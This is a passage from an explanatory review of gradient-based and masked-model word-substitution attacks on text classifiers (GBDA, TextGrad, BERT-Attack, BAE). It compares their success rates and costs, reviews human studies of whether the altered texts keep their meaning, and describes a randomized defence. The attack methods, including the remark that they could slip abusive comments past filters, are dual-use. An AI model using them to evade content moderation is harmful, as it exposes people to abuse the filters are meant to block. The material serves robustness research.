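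The second version is grammatical and uses real words, but it describes a different event. Similarly, an item about the number of personal computers in the world became one about the number of "personal consumers". The victim model changed its label to business, and a person might well do the same.

The paper also shows three altered pairs from MNLI, the natural language inference dataset, and says they keep most of the original meaning. In one, the premise is "You're the Desert Ghost" and the hypothesis is "You're a living desert camel". GBDA changed "camel" to "animal", and the victim model's prediction changed from contradiction to entailment with 51% confidence. Calling someone an animal is a much weaker claim than calling them a camel, so the premise no longer obviously contradicts the hypothesis.

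In a worse example, the premise refers to official limits on pesticides in water, and the original hypothesis said there was "no assigned value" for the maximum. GBDA changed "no" to "varying", which removes the negation. The victim model's new answer, entailment, is a reasonable reading of the altered pair. BERTScore and the fluency term evidently don't prevent a one-word change from reversing a claim. Only the third example, in which "loops of worry" became "loops of hell", comes close to keeping the meaning.

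GBDA also can't insert or delete tokens. And when the tokens it samples are joined into text, the victim model's tokenizer may split that text differently. For example, "jui" and "cy" join to make "juicy", which the tokenizer may split into "juic" and "y". This affected only about 2% of tokens, and Guo and colleagues measured accuracy after re-splitting the text.

### The transfer attack and the comparison with BERT-Attack

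A finished table can supply any number of different texts, which makes GBDA suitable for transfer attacks. Guo and colleagues built the tables on GPT-2 classifiers and then submitted up to 1,000 draws per text to a BERT classifier, stopping when its answer changed. This needs only BERT's chosen class, not its scores. They report these results:

| Texts | Attack | Accuracy after | Queries | USE similarity |
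|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | GBDA (from GPT-2) | 8.8% | 107 | 0.69 |
| | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 213 | 0.63 |
| | BAE | 13.0% | 419 | 0.75 |
| Yelp | GBDA (from GPT-2) | 2.6% | 43 | 0.83 |
| | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 273 | 0.77 |
| | BAE | 12.0% | 434 | 0.90 |
| IMDB | GBDA (from GPT-2) | 8.5% | 116 | 0.92 |
| | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 454 | 0.86 |
| | BAE | 24.0% | 592 | 0.95 |

In the table, GBDA appears to beat BERT-Attack on every measure with between a half and a sixth of the queries, but the two attacks were almost certainly tested on different classifiers. Guo and colleagues say they tested every attack on BERT classifiers from the TextAttack library. Yet every BERT-Attack figure in the table, and in the MNLI results alongside it, is identical to the one Li and colleagues had published for their own classifiers. Before the attack, those classifiers were 94.2% accurate on AG News and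 90.9% on IMDB, while the TextAttack ones were 95.1% and 93.0% accurate.

When the results are converted into success rates, GBDA leads by about 2 percentage points on AG News and 3 on Yelp and IMDB. Each test used 1,000 texts, so a 2-point gap could be due to chance even if the classifiers had been the same.

The query counts also leave out most of GBDA's computation. Before the first query to BERT, the attack runs about 1,000 random draws forwards and backwards through the GPT-2 classifier and the models that measure fluency and similarity. The attacker also needs a GPT-2 classifier trained for the same task. Counting only queries makes sense if the victim model's owner charges for them or watches for heavy use, but not for comparing how much computation the attacks need.

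GBDA averaged 107 queries per text on AG News, but most of them probably went to texts where the attack failed. If it used all 1,000 draws on each of the 8.8% of texts where it failed, those failures account for about 90 of the 107 queries, and a successful attack took only about 20 on average. An attacker who stopped after 100 draws might lose few successes and avoid most of the queries.

Guo and colleagues report that GBDA takes 20 seconds per text, which they describe as on par with BERT-Attack. Li and colleagues had measured BERT-Attack at 16 seconds on long IMDB reviews. But when Hou and colleagues later timed both attacks on the same short film review sentences, GBDA took 11.4 seconds and BERT-Attack took 1.7.

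Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) made a better comparison in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, running both attacks against the same BERT classifier on AG News. GBDA, this time using the classifier's own gradients, succeeded on 42% of texts and BERT-Attack on 30%. For both attacks, the altered texts had an average similarity of 0.93 to the originals. GBDA took 13.9 seconds per text and BERT-Attack took 5.6.

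Both success rates are far below the 97% and 89% in the original papers, where similarity was much lower. Guo and colleagues had also found that a higher λ_sim weakens the transfer attack for a given number of queries. An attack's success rate therefore means little unless similarity is reported with it. At equal similarity, the gradient attack's success rate was 12 points higher, but it took about two and a half times as long to run.

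### How TextGrad narrows the search

GBDA allows any token at any position. For a text of 43 tokens, its table holds about 1.3 million numbers, though most successful attacks change only a few words. TextGrad limits each position to 50 candidates from a masked language model, which leaves about 2,200 numbers to adjust. It works as follows:

1. It runs the original sentence, with nothing masked, through a masked language model of the same type as the victim, and keeps the 50 most probable tokens at each position. This is how BERT-Attack gets its candidates.
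2. It removes stop words, pieces of words, and antonyms listed in WordNet. It changes only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.
3. It gives each position i a probability zᵢ of changing, and each candidate j at that position a probability uᵢⱼ of being the replacement.
4. It draws 20 texts from these probabilities, computes the gradient on each, and averages the results.
5. It takes a step against the gradient and moves the probabilities back within their limits.
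6. After 20 such steps, it draws 20 texts and keeps those that fool the victim. Of these, it returns the one with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2. If none fools the victim, it starts again from new probabilities, up to ten times.

In step 4, TextGrad computes its gradients on texts made of real words, not on blends. It adjusts continuous probabilities, while the victim model receives only the kind of input it was trained on.

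The adjustment in step 5 keeps each zᵢ between 0 and 1 and their sum at or below k, the number of changes allowed. Suppose k is 2 and a step leaves four positions at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, which add up to 2.4. TextGrad subtracts the same amount from each and sets anything negative to zero. Subtracting 0.1 gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 2. TextGrad adjusts each position's candidate probabilities in a similar way so that they add up to 1.

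The loss again combines an attack term and a fluency term:

max(Z_t − max_{k≠t} Zₖ, 0) + a weight × Σᵢ zᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ (ℓ(sᵢⱼ) − ℓ(xᵢ))

Z is the victim model's logits, and t is the class it originally predicted. The function ℓ measures how improbable a word is in its position under the masked language model, so the second term penalizes replacing the original word xᵢ with a less likely candidate sᵢⱼ. The first term is zero for any draw that already changes the prediction, which leaves only the fluency term.

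With a masked model here, the attacker doesn't have to train a left-to-right model for each vocabulary. GBDA's published code included a left-to-right model that worked for BERT but not for RoBERTa or ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT. Hou and colleagues could therefore test GBDA only on BERT.

### Six attacks on one classifier

Hou and colleagues compared six attacks on SST-2, a set of short film review texts. They used an ordinary BERT classifier and one trained further on texts that TextFooler had altered. BBA is a black-box attack from 2022 that takes TextFooler's candidates and uses a statistical model of past queries to choose which to try next.

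| Attack | Success rate | Success rate on retrained BERT | Perplexity | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.8% | 43.6% | 431.4 | 1.03 |
| BERT-Attack | 86.4% | 76.4% | 410.7 | 1.69 |
| BAE | 86.6% | 77.5% | 286.6 | 1.15 |
| GBDA | 85.7% | 79.7% | 314.0 | 11.44 |
| BBA | 86.0% | 65.8% | 421.0 | 9.41 |
| TextGrad | 93.5% | 81.8% | 266.4 | 3.65 |

TextGrad's success rate was 7 percentage points higher than BERT-Attack's, but it took about twice as long. GBDA took nearly seven times as long as BERT-Attack without succeeding more often, although it held up better against a classifier trained on altered texts.

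TextGrad's low perplexity partly reflects how it chooses its result. It picks the text with the highest probability under GPT-2 from up to 20 successful ones, and Hou and colleagues then measured perplexity with a larger version of GPT-2. BERT-Attack stops at its first success, and BAE chooses among successful replacements by sentence similarity, not perplexity. Even so, BAE's perplexity was only about 20 points higher than TextGrad's.

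On AG News, BBA had a slightly higher success rate than TextGrad (74.7% against 74.5%), and its texts had less than half the perplexity (147 against 303). Hou and colleagues nevertheless write that TextGrad had a higher success rate than all the other attacks.

### Candidates and search are separate choices

BERT-Attack and TextGrad get their candidates in nearly the same way and differ mainly in how they search them. To test the search by itself, Hou and colleagues gave TextGrad's candidates to a greedy search like BERT-Attack's and to HotFlip, and ran both against the same BERT classifiers. They also ran TextGrad without its restarts, and then also without the random draws used to compute the gradient. MNLI, RTE and QNLI contain pairs of sentences. The figures are success rates.

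| Search | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 56.1% | 54.4% | 45.5% | 48.1% | 49.3% |
| Greedy | 87.8% | 88.2% | 60.7% | 68.0% | 60.4% |
| TextGrad, no restarts or draws | 78.3% | 85.4% | 59.0% | 55.1% | 54.2% |
| TextGrad, no restarts | 90.3% | 91.9% | 67.4% | 65.3% | 68.9% |
| TextGrad | 93.5% | 94.1% | 71.9% | 70.5% | 74.5% |

With the same words to choose from, the full TextGrad search beat a greedy search, which tries each word and reads the score, by 3 to 14 points. HotFlip came last on all five datasets, well behind the greedy search, even though it also uses the gradient. TextGrad without restarts or random draws also lost to the greedy search on all five. The full version's lead came from computing the gradient on many sampled texts and trying again after a failure.

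Those extra attempts take more computation. One round of TextGrad takes 400 forward and backward passes, and it averaged 1.6 to 1.8 restarts. BERT-Attack needed an average of 44 queries for the longer sentence of an MNLI pair in Li and colleagues' test. Hou and colleagues allowed the black-box attacks up to 2,000 queries, but a greedy search stops when it reaches the end of its word list, even if queries remain. A greedy search with random restarts might narrow the gap.

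TextGrad's lead over the greedy search is largest when the attacks can change very few words. With changes limited to 5% of the words in SST-2, TextGrad succeeded on 31.6% of texts and the greedy search on 18.0%. At 30%, the figures were 95.8% and 90.1%. In a 20-word sentence, 5% is one word. The greedy search may use that one change on an important word that has no damaging replacement. TextGrad adjusts the position and the replacement together, so it can select a less important word that has a damaging replacement.

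The choice of candidates matters too. Hou and colleagues took texts altered to fool BERT and tested them on RoBERTa. TextGrad's texts fooled it 65% of the time, the greedy search's 60% and BERT-Attack's 39%. TextGrad and the greedy search share a candidate set, and most of the gap to BERT-Attack seems to come from the candidates and filters rather than the search.

Unlike GBDA and TextGrad, A2T-MLM uses the gradient only to rank the words. In *WADBERT*, it had a higher success rate than BERT-Attack, BAE, CLARE and TextFooler on both sets of web requests.

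*A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2021) uses the gradient to change the masked language model itself. For each text, the attack adjusts the model's last layers until the sentences it generates fool a small stand-in classifier, with a penalty for changing too many words. It then submits those sentences to the real victim, without access to the victim's weights. On SST-2, the attack lowered a RoBERTa classifier's accuracy from 94% to 53%, while HotFlip lowered it only to 92%. Some of the generated sentences are plainly invalid, such as one that changed "flat, misguided comedy" to "witty and misguide good comedy".

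*Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2022) describes an attack that works without a masked model. It adds a vector to each token's embedding, penalises the total length of these vectors so that most shrink to zero, and moves the remaining altered embeddings to the nearest real tokens. The attack cut a GPT-2 classifier's accuracy on AG News to 0.4%, compared with the 6.6% Guo and colleagues reported for GBDA, but the altered texts were slightly less similar to the originals (0.87 against 0.90). One successful attack replaced "Linux" with "PC" in a story about phone network equipment, which changed the story's facts by naming a different product.

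### Whether the altered texts are still valid

In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests on AG News, TextGrad succeeded on 86% of texts against BERT, compared with 30% for BERT-Attack. But its texts had an average similarity to the originals of 0.77, compared with 0.93 for BERT-Attack. TextFooler succeeded on 79% with a similarity of 0.84 and took half as long as TextGrad. Against RoBERTa, TextFooler succeeded more often than TextGrad, 84% to 79%. The gap between TextGrad and BERT-Attack therefore reflects how far each attack may stray from the original as much as it reflects the value of the gradient.

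*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test for attacks on models that mark the part of an image described in a written request. An attack succeeded only if the new request was a valid paraphrase and made the marked area at least 5% less accurate. Across six models and two datasets, GBDA succeeded on 2% to 19% of requests, while asking a language model, Qwen3, to paraphrase the request succeeded on 21% to 33%.

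The comparison may favour the paraphrases somewhat, because Qwen3 also judged which requests were valid. Zinkovich and colleagues checked this judging against human labels and found that only 67% of the requests it accepted were valid. Still, GBDA used the victim's gradients, while the simple prompt included no information about the victim.

Hou and colleagues took 100 SST-2 sentences that both TextGrad and BAE had attacked successfully, and asked four people to label each altered version positive or negative. On average, their labels matched the original labels for 43.5% of TextGrad's sentences and 39.75% of BAE's. Hou and colleagues present this as a slight advantage for TextGrad, but the difference is too small to mean much with 100 sentences.

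It matters more that both figures are below the roughly 50% that random guessing would produce with two labels. People who didn't choose the original label were choosing the one the victim had switched to, so they agreed with the supposedly fooled classifier more often than with the original label. Hou and colleagues didn't include unaltered sentences, so the test can't show how often these people would have disagreed with the labels anyway. Such disagreement probably doesn't explain figures this low, because people in Garg and Ramakrishnan's study correctly identified the sentiment of at least 90% of unaltered sentences. On this evidence, many of the successes counted in TextGrad's 93.5% were probably not adversarial examples.

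## Human tests of whether the meaning survives

The four people who judged TextGrad's sentences only labeled each one positive or negative, which tests whether the label survives an attack. Other researchers have asked people whether the meaning survives, or whether the text looks computer-altered. The answers depend heavily on the question and on how much of the text people see.

### Limits set by people

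A standard survey question is how similar two sentences are. Morris and colleagues found that this wording makes word replacement attacks look better than they are, because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words. They instead showed people the original and altered texts side by side with the differences highlighted, and asked them to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They set the pass mark at an average of 4 (agree). For each attack method and dataset, ten people rated each of 100 successful attacks.

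TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one of TextFooler's worse texts, "surprisingly romantic ride" became "surprisingly sappy motorbike". In a separate test, people read a mix of original and altered film review sentences and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They picked out 57% of TextFooler's sentences and wrongly suspected 19% of the originals.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits until people agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. After collecting ratings of word pairs, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the counter-fitted vectors of the old and new words, compared with 0.5 in TextAttack's version of TextFooler. For whole texts, they tried five limits and settled on a minimum similarity of 0.98. They measured this with a version of BERT trained to compare sentences, so 0.98 isn't a recommended setting for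 USE. They also rejected any swap that introduced an error the grammar checker LanguageTool could detect.

| Texts | Success, usual limits | Success, stricter limits | Meaning rating, usual | Meaning rating, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Film review sentences (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
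| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in attack success. When Morris and colleagues removed only that limit, the success rate rose again to between 53% and 87%. Removing only the limit on sentence similarity raised it to just 23% to 45%, and removing the grammar check changed it by less than two percentage points.

The stricter limits also block some good swaps. With its original limits, TextFooler fooled the classifier by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which a reader would hardly object to, but the stricter attack failed on that sentence. With a perfect filter, success rates would therefore probably be somewhat higher than those in the table.

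Some bad swaps still pass the stricter attack's checks. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) noticed that this attack often changes only a word's ending. In one news item, it changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed". Different forms of one word have very similar vectors, so they pass even a strict similarity limit, and LanguageTool misses many of them. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per news item into the wrong form, LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors on average. People could still tell the stricter attack's sentences from originals slightly better than chance, with 58.8% accuracy, compared to 69.2% for TextFooler's.

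### Fitting the context and keeping the meaning

Morris and colleagues tested only attacks that take their replacement words from counter-fitted vectors. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues tested one such attack along with BERT-Attack, BAE and the WordNet-based PWWS. They ran TextAttack's versions of all four against BERT classifiers for AG News and short Yelp reviews.

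Raters judged single word swaps rather than whole texts. Ten people rated each of 100 word pairs per attack without context, and five people rated each of another 100 inside an 11-word excerpt with the changed word highlighted. The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree that the meaning survives) to 7 (strongly agree), with 5 meaning "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
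|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

None of the attacks reached the middle of the scale, and the two that use BERT scored lowest. BERT proposes words that fit the sentence, but a word can fit and still reverse its meaning. In a first trial by Hauser and colleagues, many raters agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, so the researchers added a note explaining that both words fit "Today was a ___ day" even though they have opposite meanings.

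*Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from BAE. A reviewer wrote that a film at its best "resembles a bad high school production of grease". BAE replaced "bad" with "great", and the classifier's prediction changed from negative to positive. The new sentence is as fluent as the original, but the comparison is now favorable.

BAE received low ratings even though the version Hauser and colleagues tested requires a USE similarity of at least 0.936, compared with only 0.2 for their version of BERT-Attack. Chiang and Lee's measurements help explain why. They replaced one to ten words in AG News items with different kinds of words and computed the USE similarity each time. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did, and even random common words mostly left it above 0.8. Requiring a minimum score therefore can't reliably block replacements that reverse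 the meaning.

They also list BAE as comparing each new version of a text with the version just before the latest swap, so small losses of similarity can add up unnoticed over several swaps. This would explain how BAE's finished texts could average below the stated minimum similarity on one of Garg and Ramakrishnan's datasets.

### How many of BERT's proposals are synonyms

Chiang and Lee also examined the candidate words. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in AG News items, they collected three lists of 30 candidates, one from the counter-fitted vectors, one from BERT with the word masked, and one from BERT with the word visible. They sorted the candidates using WordNet, which lists the synonyms of each sense of a word separately. The table gives the average number of each kind per list.

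| Source of candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |
| BERT, word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |

BERT produced a synonym in the right sense about once in every seven lists when the word was visible, and about once in every twelve when it was masked. It produced antonyms almost as often as these synonyms when the word was masked.

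Chiang and Lee write that BERT-Attack masks the word it replaces and that BAE leaves it visible. The papers that introduced the two attacks describe the reverse, so the figure of 0.14 belongs to BERT-Attack and 0.08 to BAE. With that correction, the order of the figures matches the human ratings, in which TextFooler did best, followed by BERT-Attack and then BAE.

WordNet is probably too strict a test, though. In the news headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date", BERT proposed replacing "Sets" with "announces" when the original word was visible. An editor could make that change without misleading anyone, but WordNet doesn't list the two as synonyms. Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that WordNet is too strict, since BERT's top 50 suggestions with the word visible matched a human answer about 90% of the time. Their test used different sentences and longer lists, but those differences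 seem too small to explain the whole gap between 90% and one list in seven.

Chiang and Lee reply that being a synonym in WordNet is a minimum requirement, and that a word that fails it is unlikely to preserve the meaning. They didn't ask people to rate the roughly 28 candidates per list that fell under "everything else", but many are plainly unusable. For "Private" in the same headline, BERT's proposals with the word masked included "google", "ukrainian", "facebook" and "donald". A dictionary with more synonyms would make more of the candidates acceptable, but most of the list would still be wrong.

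Even replacing words only with WordNet synonyms can change the meaning. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 swaps that PWWS had made on AG News and found that 75% used a synonym for the wrong sense of the original word, as when "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos". They used an automatic tool to identify the sense of each original word, so they may have misclassified some swaps. But the human ratings support their finding, since PWWS's average dropped from 3.83 to 2.70 when people saw the words in context.

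### From single swaps to whole attacks

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every swap in it rates above 5. If a share q of all swaps are valid and each swap is independent of the others, an attack that changes i words is valid with probability qⁱ. With p(i) as the share of successful attacks that change i words, the share of valid attacks is

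P(valid) = Σᵢ p(i) qⁱ

For BERT-Attack, q is 0.07, so a one-word attack is valid 7% of the time, a two-word attack 0.49% (0.07 × 0.07) and a three-word attack about 0.03%. Hauser and colleagues weighted these rates by the number of words each attack changed. They estimated that fewer than 2% of BERT-Attack's successes are valid, and that nearly all of those change a single word. Their estimates for the other attacks were about 4% for TextFooler, slightly under 4% for PWWS and about 1% for BAE.

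Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that swaps in the same text aren't independent, since each one affects which words the attack chooses next. If the swaps in a text were always all valid or all invalid, an attack of any length would be valid 7% of the time, compared with 0.49% for a two-word attack with independent swaps. Dropping the independence assumption therefore can't raise the estimate above 7%, provided that short attacks contain swaps of the same quality as long ones.

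That condition may matter more than independence. For example, if a quarter of successful attacks change one word and the rest change five, the one-word attacks supply only about 6% of all swaps. If people accepted those swaps and rejected the rest, a survey of random swaps would find about 6% valid, even though 25% of the attacks were valid.

The real gap can't be that extreme, but one-word attacks probably contain better swaps than average. Hauser and colleagues note that all the attacks except PWWS pick the last swap to keep the sentence as similar as possible, and in a one-word attack the last swap is the only one. They use this to argue that their estimate is too generous. That may be right for long attacks, where the earlier swaps would be worse than average, but it implies the opposite for one-word attacks, which provide nearly all the valid cases.

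The 7% is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 swaps, seven of which fell in this group. A sample of that size is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%, so the estimate of "fewer than 2%" is rough. The evidence is much stronger for the weaker claim that most of BERT-Attack's successes include at least one swap that people reject.

### Requiring similar words

Because the raters had accepted more swaps between words with similar vectors, Hauser and colleagues reran the attacks, requiring each replacement to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word in the counter-fitted vectors. Morris and colleagues chose a much stricter minimum of 0.9.

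| Attack | AG News, no limit | AG News, with limit | Yelp, no limit | Yelp, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 20.7% | 93.5% | 49.5% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 16.4% | 92.2% | 33.3% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 0.3% | 31.5% | 0.4% |

Roughly three quarters of BERT-Attack's success on AG News therefore depended on words that aren't even loosely similar to the originals. Such words seem to work so well because swapping them in often removes evidence for the correct topic and adds evidence for a wrong one. In the training data, 66% of the words BERT-Attack replaced were relatively more frequent in news items of the correct topic than in those of any other topic, compared with only 23% of the replacements.

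TextFooler already had the word limit, but its sentence check shared BAE's flaw of comparing each version only with the previous one. When Hauser and colleagues changed the check to compare each version with the original text, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Raising the word limit to 0.8 and the USE limit to 0.90 lowered the rates further, to 7.5% on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp.

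A swap can pass the limit and still be invalid. Chiang and Lee found that similarity in the counter-fitted vectors separates synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but is poor at separating synonyms that match the word's sense from those that don't. Hauser and colleagues collected their ratings before adding the limit, so the 20.7% that remained for BERT-Attack probably includes many invalid texts.

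They also tested a two-step defence. During training, the defender uses the gradient to find the 40% of words that matter most in each batch of texts, replaces them with random words whose similarity is above 0.5, and trains the classifier on both versions. When the classifier receives a new text, the defender makes eight copies, replaces a random 40% of the words in each with similar words, and adds up the classifier's logits over the copies. An attack usually depends on a few exact words, so random changes tend to undo it.

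| Attack, with the 0.5 word limit | Texts | Ordinary classifier | After training step | After both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | AG News | 20.7% | 18.6% | 3.7% |
| BERT-Attack | Yelp | 49.5% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| TextFooler | AG News | 85.0% | 52.4% | 3.9% |
| TextFooler | Yelp | 90.5% | 29.8% | 4.4% |

Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by less than one point on both datasets. Training took five and a half hours on AG News, compared with 160 hours for a method that runs a real attack during training. The slower method protected the model better on AG News than the training step alone, reducing BERT-Attack's success to 9.4%.

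The defence is probably weaker than the results after both steps suggest. The attacks searched for texts that fooled the classifier without its second step, and the researchers then applied that step to the finished texts. A real attacker would query the complete system and could keep searching until a text still fooled it after the random replacements. Hauser and colleagues expect this to remain difficult because the randomness makes it harder to tell which words matter, but they didn't test it. They also tested the defence against BERT-Attack only with the word limit in place, so the results give little evidence of how well it would work against the unrestricted attack, which succeeded on 79% of texts.

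### What readers notice

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger survey, with 378 people and nine attacks. They used TextAttack to attack sentiment classifiers for film and business reviews and kept only texts of at most 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered texts and five unrelated originals, one at a time, and chose each text's sentiment and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Participants then saw four more altered texts, were told how many words had changed in each, and tried to find the changed words. Finally, they compared those four texts with their originals and rated how well the meaning survived, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (fully).

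FGA and IGA in the table are later versions of the genetic attack. PSO also evolves a population of texts, and Kuleshov is another greedy attack.

| Texts | Correct label | Judged computer-altered | Changed words found | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | – |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 57.8% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 54.7% | 2.47 |
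| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 45.3% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 39.4% | 1.70 |

BAE and CLARE most clearly show the difference between fitting the context and keeping the meaning. Readers suspected texts altered by these attacks less often than TextFooler's and had more trouble finding the changed words. When they compared altered texts with the originals, they reported new grammatical errors in 16% of CLARE's texts and 29% of BAE's, against 51% of TextFooler's. But they chose the correct sentiment for barely more than half of BAE's and CLARE's texts, and guessing would get half right.

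BERT-Attack had much less of this advantage. People suspected its texts slightly more often than TextFooler's and reported new grammatical errors in 55% of them. One likely reason is that BERT receives the original word as input and produces other forms of it that don't fit the sentence, such as "stronger" in the wine example. BERT-Attack's attempts to assemble words from pieces may also contribute.

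Asking people to choose between two labels also hides some of the damage, because people who can't tell will often guess correctly. If every text that lost its original sentiment clearly switched to the opposite one, this happened to about 23% of BERT-Attack's texts and 43% of BAE's and CLARE's. If those texts instead became unclear and people were guessing, the shares would be about twice as high. The same calculation gives 4% to 7% for TextFooler, whose score isn't significantly different from that of the originals.

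Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across levels of alteration, up to 40% of the words. For attacks that usually change only a few words, such as CLARE, the chosen texts were therefore more heavily altered than normal. That probably made them look more suspicious, since suspicion rose with the number of changed words. The sampling may not have had much effect on how people labeled the texts, because the researchers found no link between the number of changes and whether people chose the correct label. FGA and IGA never change more than 20% of the words, which gives them an advantage when attacks are compared on suspicion.

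### Why the attacks' own tests look better

The papers that introduced BERT-Attack and BAE reported much better results. In their tests, people chose the correct label for about 85% of altered texts from both BERT-Attack (on film reviews) and BAE, compared with 71.1% for BERT-Attack and 55.4% for BAE in the larger survey.

Text length explains part of the difference for BERT-Attack. A full IMDB review contains many signs of the reviewer's opinion, so a few swaps rarely outweigh them, while in a text of at most 50 words, one swap can remove the only opinion word.

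As published, BERT-Attack and BAE both filter out antonyms in sentiment tasks, but the TextAttack library's version of BERT-Attack doesn't. Zhang and colleagues also used TextAttack when BAE changed "bad" to "great", so the library's version of BAE either has no such filter or has one that misses obvious reversals. Some of the fall from 85% to 55% may therefore reflect TextAttack's version of BAE rather than the published attack.

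Tests of meaning differ even more in what they show people. Li and colleagues' judges rated altered and original texts separately. Hauser and colleagues point out that people comparing two long documents are unlikely to check every detail and will probably call them similar. They showed only the words around a swap, which made the change hard to miss. Their method is better for finding damage to the meaning, but it could exaggerate that damage if the rest of the text makes the intended meaning clear.

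The tests also used few judges. Dyrmishi and colleagues count two for TextFooler's own test, three each for BERT-Attack and BAE, and five for CLARE. A small panel can rate many texts, but the results depend heavily on how its members understood the instructions.

### Whether keeping the label is enough

A text can keep its label but lose its meaning, so the estimate that fewer than 2% of BERT-Attack's successes are valid is compatible with the finding that people correctly labelled 71% of its texts. For example, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens" in a lukewarm film review. The phrase no longer makes sense, but the review is still negative, and the classifier wrongly labelled it positive.

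For a sentiment classifier, testing whether the label stays the same is closer to the definition of an adversarial example than testing whether the meaning survives. Hauser and colleagues' estimate understates how often the classifier made a mistake.

Keeping the label may also be enough for an attacker. Someone trying to get an abusive comment past a filter may not care whether the exact insult survives, as long as people still find the comment abusive. For *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) had five people rate each of 5,581 texts altered by twelve attacks. About 81% of the abusive comments still counted as abusive, while only about half of the sentiment texts kept their label.

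Their scoring rule may exaggerate that contrast. People rated each text from 1 to 5, and a positive or negative text rated 3 counted as having lost its label. Asthana and colleagues also didn't report ratings for unaltered texts, so some of the losses may reflect ordinary disagreement among raters. Even so, the figure for abuse suggests that many of these attacks would work against a real filter.

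Other attackers need to preserve more than the label. An altered false news story has to make the same false claim, and a phishing email has to look genuine. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite an altered news story that got past a detector but referred to "Donald Hobo", which few readers would take seriously. They conclude that researchers should specify the kind of attacker they are studying and choose their tests to match. They accept that human judgements may be unnecessary when no person reads the text.

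### What people have judged of gradient attacks

Most of this evidence concerns black-box attacks. Neither Morris and colleagues nor Hauser and colleagues included gradient attacks in their surveys, and Dyrmishi and colleagues left out HotFlip because it wasn't compatible with recent BERT-based models.

Xu and colleagues compared HotFlip with TextFooler by asking people whether each altered text was a good paraphrase, how natural it sounded and what sentiment it expressed. They used 50 texts for each attack at each level of classifier accuracy. On restaurant reviews of up to 50 words, people rated HotFlip's texts as poor paraphrases and TextFooler's as better. HotFlip's texts sounded almost as natural as the originals when the attack had lowered the classifier's accuracy to about 90%, but less natural when accuracy had fallen to about 70%.

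Their HotFlip used ordinary GloVe vectors and no checks on meaning, while TextFooler used counter-fitted vectors and several checks. The difference in paraphrase quality may come from those choices rather than from the gradient. In Asthana and colleagues' survey, which also included HotFlip, every attack kept between 61% and 74% of the labels, so HotFlip was within 13 percentage points of each black-box attack on that measure.

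There is less evidence about the newer gradient attacks. The four-person test of TextGrad compared it only with BAE, and none of the larger surveys included TextGrad or GBDA. Those surveys also didn't have people rate gradient-chosen swaps on the scale that Hauser and colleagues used for BERT-Attack, with both kinds of attack given the same candidate words and limits.

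## Gradient and masked-model swaps under the same search

Tamber and colleagues (ICML 2026) compared how well gradient-chosen swaps and swaps proposed by a masked language model fool a victim model when both use the same search. The victim models score texts instead of classifying them.

### Three kinds of scoring model

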